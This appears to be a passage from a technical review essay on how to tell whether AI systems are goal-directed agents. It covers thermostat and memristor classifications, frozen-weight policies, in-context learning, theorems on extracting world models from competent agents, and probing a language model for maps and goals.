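Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in Class I, even those that adjust their own thresholds, but a thermostat does not fit the equation for that class. In Class I, it must be possible to work out the input from the output, apart from noise, and an output of "on" shows only that the room is below 20 °C. They list thresholding among the things a Class II transformation can do, so by their equations the thermostat seems to belong there. The "thermostatic switch" in their simulation is a timer, because it changes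 the gain on a fixed schedule regardless of the input.

The border between Class II and Class III is also unclear. Kagan and colleagues' example of Class II is the memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Its resistance changes, but they say its rule is fixed because the equations for that change are fixed. Their Class III example is a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity. Fixed equations govern that adjustment too. In general, we can treat the current rule as part of the system's state, s:

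R(t) = F(sₜ, I(t)) + ε(t), where sₜ₊₁ = G(sₜ, R(t))

Here F applies the rule stored in s to the input. F and G never change, so any Class III system is also a system with memory and a fixed rule.

Kagan and colleagues could reply that the extra variables differ because they change slowly. In their simulations, they drive each memristor with a repeating signal and plot its output against its input. The ordinary memristor's plot retraces the same loop, while the adaptive one's loop gradually drifts. But the ordinary memristor also takes time to settle, so an observer has to decide how long to wait before counting drift as a change of rule.

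### Policies with frozen weights

Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they deploy it. Suppose that, after training, someone reverses a maze-walker's controls so that "left" moves it right. If its network is feed-forward and sees only the current square, the network will keep giving the old commands and the walker will run into walls. The network would learn the new controls if the developers resumed training.

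Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent but the trained policy, in general, is not. They treat the thermostat the same way. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with its creation process counts as an agent. Kagan and colleagues' hierarchy gives a similar result. During training, the network's outputs affect the rewards that change its weights, which puts it in Class III. Once the weights are frozen, it drops to a lower class.

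Kenton and colleagues recommend including a system's creation process when looking for goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Everitt says a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers, and a spinal reflex from evolution. Everitt hopes to distinguish these from "proper agents", such as humans, that adapt without anyone redesigning them.

Including the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. The lookup table and the counter that ignores its input would both qualify, since their makers would have built them differently if the outputs had had different effects. Including the creation process also changes which goal the test finds. If the exit was in the top right corner of every training maze, the algorithm would label reaching the exit as the utility, because moving the reward would change what training produced. It would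 do so even if the trained policy headed for the top right corner instead of the exit, so the test would identify what training rewarded rather than what the policy learned to seek.

### Memory or a new rule

Freezing the weights does not always stop a system from adapting. For example, a mechanical mouse on Kenton and colleagues' ice could have one bit of memory that sets its next move. The mouse keeps the bit if it gets the cheese and flips the bit if it doesn't. If moves to the right succeed 70% of the time and moves to the left 30%, the mouse goes right in 70% of trials in the long run.

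| Experiment | Share of moves to the right |
|---|---|
| Cheese on the right 90% of the time | 70% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 30% |
| Mouse's choice has no effect on its position | 50%, wherever the cheese is |
| Cheese handed out at random | 50%, however slippery the ice is |

Whether the mouse is an agent depends on what counts as its decision rule. If the rule is how often the mouse goes right, it responds to the cheese in the way the algorithm tests for, so the mouse is an agent. (The correctness proof doesn't cover this case, because the mouse doesn't always make the best choice.) If the rule is "repeat a move that worked and change one that failed", it never changes, so the mouse is not an agent. Similarly, the mouse is in Class II if its bit counts as a memory, and in Class III if the bit counts as the rule "go right" or "go left". The same question arises for the planner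 when someone updates its map, because its moves change but its search program does not.

Abel, Precup and colleagues show that the ambiguity is general in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They define an agent, or equivalently a policy, as a fixed function from everything that has happened so far to the next action. They prove that any agent can also be described as switching between simpler policies, and that there are infinitely many sets of these to choose from. The mechanical mouse, for example, can be described as switching forever between "always left" and "always right". They treat such switching as the sign of learning, so whether a system is still learning depends on which policies we take as the basic ones.

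This is a practical problem with language models, which can learn a task from examples or instructions in their context window while their weights stay the same. *Nested Learning* defines this in-context learning broadly, as a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as a learning method that does not train parameters.

The mathematics supports both descriptions. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a layer with weights W that receives the numbers a when there is no prompt and a′ when there is one. They show that a change to the weights can replace the prompt:

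(W + ΔW) a = W a′, where ΔW = W (a′ − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers, suppose the weight W is 2 and the prompt raises the input from 3 to 4.5. The layer then gives 2 × 4.5 = 9. Removing the prompt and raising W to 3 gives 3 × 3, which is also 9. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extend the proof to whole networks of the kind in use today. When they removed the prompt from the language model Gemma 3 and changed its weights to compensate, its predictions stayed almost exactly the same.

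The equivalence shows that we can't tell from a model's outputs whether its state or its rule has changed, but it doesn't prove that a prompt changes the rule. Dherin and colleagues stress that the equivalent computation "is never performed on the hardware", and their result holds even for an untrained network with random weights. The replacement weights also have to be recalculated for every token, and weights that last for only one token hardly count as a rule. A single change that worked for many tokens would be a better candidate, and Dherin and colleagues experiment with approximations of this kind.

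We can measure how much a model has taken in without settling this. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, compare data in the context with data that further training has written into the weights. They measure the value of each by how many bits it saves when the model predicts new data. The same formula applies to both:

average saving = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

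Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, for instance about the format of an answer. Decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best its memory allows. A model can predict better without acting differently, so a large improvement in prediction doesn't show that a policy has adapted.

Suppose a language model with frozen weights is steering the maze-walker when someone reverses the left and right controls. After the command "left" moves the walker right, the model swaps the two commands for the rest of the run. Whether this counts as adapting depends on what we treat as the model's rule.

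| What counts as the rule | What changes during the run | Kenton and colleagues | Kagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, which turn the whole context into the next move | The state | Not an agent | Class II |
| The weights and the context so far | The rule | Agent | Class III |

Under Everitt's proposal to use the rounds of a repeated game, the choice between these rows depends on what counts as a round. If each move is a round, the context carries over and the rule changes between rounds. If each run is a round and the context is erased at the end, the rule stays the same until someone retrains the model.

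Researchers could avoid having to draw a line between state and rule by reporting how quickly a system's behaviour adjusts, and to which changes. With crossed controls, the feed-forward walker never recovers by itself, the language model recovers within a few moves, and the training process might need thousands of runs. Researchers would still have to choose which changes to try and how long to wait. But these results are more useful to an engineer who has put a barrier in front of a deployed system and wants to know whether it will find a way round.

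## World models and goals inside a trained policy

An engineer who wants to know whether a system will find a way around a new barrier could also look inside it for parts that would let it do so, such as a map and a search program. This would be unnecessary if good performance guaranteed that such parts existed. The agent structure problem is to determine under what conditions agent-like behavior implies an agent-like structure. On a common working definition, such a structure has a model of the world, a planning process that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of what the system values.

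The standard counterexample is the lookup table. Any policy that runs for a limited time can be written as a table that lists its action after every possible sequence of observations and contains no planner. The usual reply is to limit the length of the policy's description, since a table soon becomes far longer than a planner that does the same job. If a system receives one bit at each step, a table for the first 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows.

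A size limit does not quite solve the problem, because some short policies succeed without a model. In a maze without loops, following the left-hand wall always leads to the exit, so the tasks must be varied enough that such shortcuts fail. A capable program also does not have to keep its parts separate. It could improve its plan slightly using one guess about the world, then slightly more using another, without storing a single model that represents its beliefs. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of how agent-like a structure is, so there is no precise general statement to prove.

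### Extracting a world model with bets

The best-known theorem in this area, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns only the world model. It applies to a deterministic policy that receives a goal as one of its inputs. A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such lists, and its depth is the length of the longest list. "Fetch the key, then open the door" has a depth of 2. The policy counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For example, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, a competent policy must succeed at least 60% of the time.

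The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. Its rules must not change, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other.

A world model here is an estimate, for every state and action, of the probability P that the action leads to a given next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ that satisfies

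|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is one half, n is 101 and δ is 0, the estimate is within 7 percentage points of the truth. If the agent succeeds only half as often as possible, the estimate is still within 10 points. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, with n still 101 and δ still 0, the permitted error is more than four times P, so an agent could meet the conditions without having learned that the event can happen.

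The extraction method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose a walker is on an icy floor, where the command "right" works 70% of the time on a certain square. A researcher gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Start with the command "left", and then have "right" work at most r times in ten tries on that square.
- Start with the command "up", and then have "right" work more than r times in ten tries.

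The walker's first command shows which bet it has taken. The better bet is "up" when r is 6, winning 65% of the time, and "left" when r is 7, winning 62% of the time. A researcher who sees the walker switch from "up" to "left" at 7 can conclude that "right" works between about 64% and 74% of the time, and more tries would narrow the range.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents that had explored for longer could achieve deeper goals, and the models extracted from them were more accurate, with the average error falling roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still worked when the average failure rate was low.

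They also prove that an agent needs no world model if its first action settles whether it achieves each of its goals. An agent choosing between two doors only needs to know which is more likely to open, and knowing this doesn't limit what either door's probability of opening could be.

### Random policies, hidden states and uneven competence

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that involve chance. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because a policy that chooses its bets by coin toss has at least half the best possible chance of winning, yet its bets reveal nothing. For an event with probability one half and bets on 100 tries, the error is at most 9 percentage points when δ is 0.2 and 18 when δ is 0.49.

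The extension also covers agents that cannot see the true state, even if every square looks the same to them. The goals still refer to the true squares, and a walker that moves at random will eventually visit the required square as often as necessary. Only the opening bet therefore requires knowledge, and the walker can win without being able to tell that it has won. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the hidden world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

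Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses bets about future observations instead, and requires only a low average failure rate. An agent can do well on these bets only if its memory separates histories that lead to clearly different odds. But as Nayebi points out, no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. The structure that such a result guarantees therefore depends on which tasks someone chose.

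Real agents are also better at some things than others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a memoryless policy is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 it falls short of the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. The researchers therefore check one transition at a time. In a maze of 625 squares, their agent planned its routes with an incomplete model. It fetched a key and opened a door by nearly the best route when the task depended on transitions that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops when the task depended on transitions that had failed.

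The check requires researchers to already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the world under which the same behaviour looks competent. A walker that keeps entering a dead end might have a bad map or a bad planner, and researchers cannot tell which from its moves alone.

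### How much an optimal policy reveals

These theorems concern agents that can pursue many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask what can be learned from a policy that is optimal for just one goal. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and the mⁿ deterministic policies whose action depends only on the current state. The reward depends on the state and cannot be the same in every state.

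Suppose an observer starts by treating all possible environments as equally likely. Each policy is then the best one in an equal share of them, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment that favours one policy into an environment that favours another. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves one part in mⁿ of the possibilities, which amounts to

log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

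With 10 states and 4 actions, this is 20 bits. That is a small part of a full description of the environment, which would list 360 separate probabilities. For a thermostat with two states ("below 20 °C" and "not below") and two heater settings, it is 2 bits.

The 20 bits come from knowing the reward and knowing that the policy is the best one for it, so the number does not measure how sophisticated the policy is. A policy that takes the same action in all ten states also provides 20 bits if the observer knows that it is optimal. A table filled in by rolling dice provides no information, even if it happens to have the same entries. The amount also depends on the observer's starting assumptions. An engineer who already knows that "left" usually moves a walker left would learn at most 20 bits, and probably fewer.

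### Why a world model is not enough

The world-model theorems do not distinguish a planner from a lookup table, because the extraction method uses only the policy. For a walker that can move left or right in a corridor of three squares and never has to stop, there are 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of square, move and next square. With about 100 bets for each combination, a table of about 1,800 opening moves, plus directions for getting back to each square, would be enough for the proof. Someone could extract an accurate world model from this table even though the table never plans. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the system uses the model to plan.

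The theorems also assume that the tester sets the goals. A policy that always heads for the top right corner has no input for a goal, so the tester can't offer it bets. A language model can accept such bets, but its choices would show how well it pursues assigned goals, and it might also have goals that nobody assigned.

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three procedures. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and an environment, and their method recovers the environment from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three items, but someone trying to discover an unfamiliar system's goal may have only the policy.

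A system can also have a world model without having a goal, as with the transformers that only learned to predict random processes. Finding a world model is still useful evidence that a system could plan.

### Looking for goals in the weights

Another approach is to look for the goal itself with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read some property from a network's internals. Rajcic and Søgaard tried this on the simplest networks they could, training up to 1,000 linear networks on one of two tasks each. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between tasks. They then used probes to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Once there were enough networks to give reliable results, both linear and non-linear probes did no better than chance.

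Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. They acknowledge that the type of probe might explain why probing failed, but think this is unlikely because both types they used failed.

The weights must contain the information about behaviour, since they determine every output. A researcher could probably identify the task by running both sets of points through each network and counting the errors, unless the same dividing line happened to work for both tasks. The information may be hard to extract because of its form. For example, a network with two layers of one unit each multiplies its input by 6 whether its weights are 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. A linear probe adds up weights and cannot calculate their product. A non-linear probe could in principle learn to do so, but might need more examples.

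The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust probes that compare raw weights across separately trained networks. It is less informative about probes that read one network's activations while it runs. The tasks were also classification problems, so the networks had goals only in the sense that training optimized them for an objective.

### A language model's map and plans

Arghal and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it navigated to a goal square. They gave the model the whole grid as text, one token per square, and it chose one move at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities. They tested ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each grid, for 3,000 runs in total.

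Useless keys also affected which route the model chose. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% when there was no key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained probes to predict the contents of each grid square from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. A non-linear probe was about 70% accurate, and a linear one did much worse. The resulting maps were imprecise about walls but placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions on average, even in the largest grids.

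Behaviour alone can't show whether a bad move was sensible given a mistaken map, so Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map as well as on the real grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

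That explanation is reasonable, but the figures do not establish it. In nearly every condition, the model's moves agreed with the real grid more often than with the decoded map. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves are usually optimal, so many moves would count as optimal even on a map with the goal in the wrong place. Comparing the 58% with the result for maps from unrelated grids would show how much of it is coincidence. When Arghal and colleagues allowed for several possible positions of the model and its goal, agreement with the decoded map rose above agreement with the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes a move more likely to count as optimal.

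Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the written reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, it did worse on sequences this long, and the decoded maps were also less accurate. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from encoding the overall layout towards encoding the next move. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because routes often continue in a straight line, and a probe could learn that pattern without decoding a plan.

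Changing the activations is a stronger test of whether the model uses this information. Arghal and colleagues replaced them with activations from grids in which the model or its goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced every layer, either at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid tokens comes close to giving the model a different grid. Changing a single layer at the kind of token where the probes had found the maps did not change the moves. The study therefore shows that the model's activations contain a rough map and some information about coming moves, but it does not yet show that the model uses what the probes read to choose its moves.

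Even a perfect map would not show whether the model was trying to reach the goal square or avoid it, because the model would need to represent the square's location in either case. Researchers could run the model on the same grids with instructions to reach the square and then to avoid it, and look for a difference in its activations. This would test more directly whether researchers can read a goal from the model.

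### One goal in many forms

Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if different internal structures can give a system that property. If reaching the exit is a goal of both the planner and the lookup table, that goal is multiply realisable. Function-preserving rewrites show that even one policy can have many internal forms. Rajcic and Søgaard see this as a serious challenge to any probe that relies only on internal states.

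A universal probe is the hardest case because it would have to recognise the same goal in networks it wasn't trained on. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing their probes on one model. But a probe for goals needs examples of the same network pursuing different goals. Researchers can get these examples from a language model by changing its instructions, but not from a maze policy with one fixed goal.

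Nayebi partly answers the more general worry. If two agents perform almost optimally on the same bets, and neither keeps more distinctions in memory than it needs, they must divide past histories into the same groups. They may encode those groups differently, but each encoding can be translated into the other. This suggests that agents with different internal forms can still have a common structure to find. However, the result concerns what agents remember about the world, not what they value, and trained networks probably keep many distinctions that they don't need.

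Some systems may have no part that represents their goal. The policy "always go right" reaches the end of a corridor without containing any description of the exit. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which the brain activity of mice tracked their progress through a task, and argue that the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it.

They also object that a goal may lie partly outside the system. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. Similarly, suppose the same network controls two robots in different buildings and always steers them towards green lights, which mark exits in one building and fire extinguishers in the other. If we say that the first robot is looking for exits and the second for extinguishers, we could not tell which goal a robot has by inspecting the network, because both robots run the same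 weights.

An engineer could describe the goal more narrowly as "reach a green light" and find out separately what the lights mark in each building. Those two facts would be enough to predict where either robot will go. The objection therefore makes it harder to name a system's goal than to predict where the system will go when an exit has no light.
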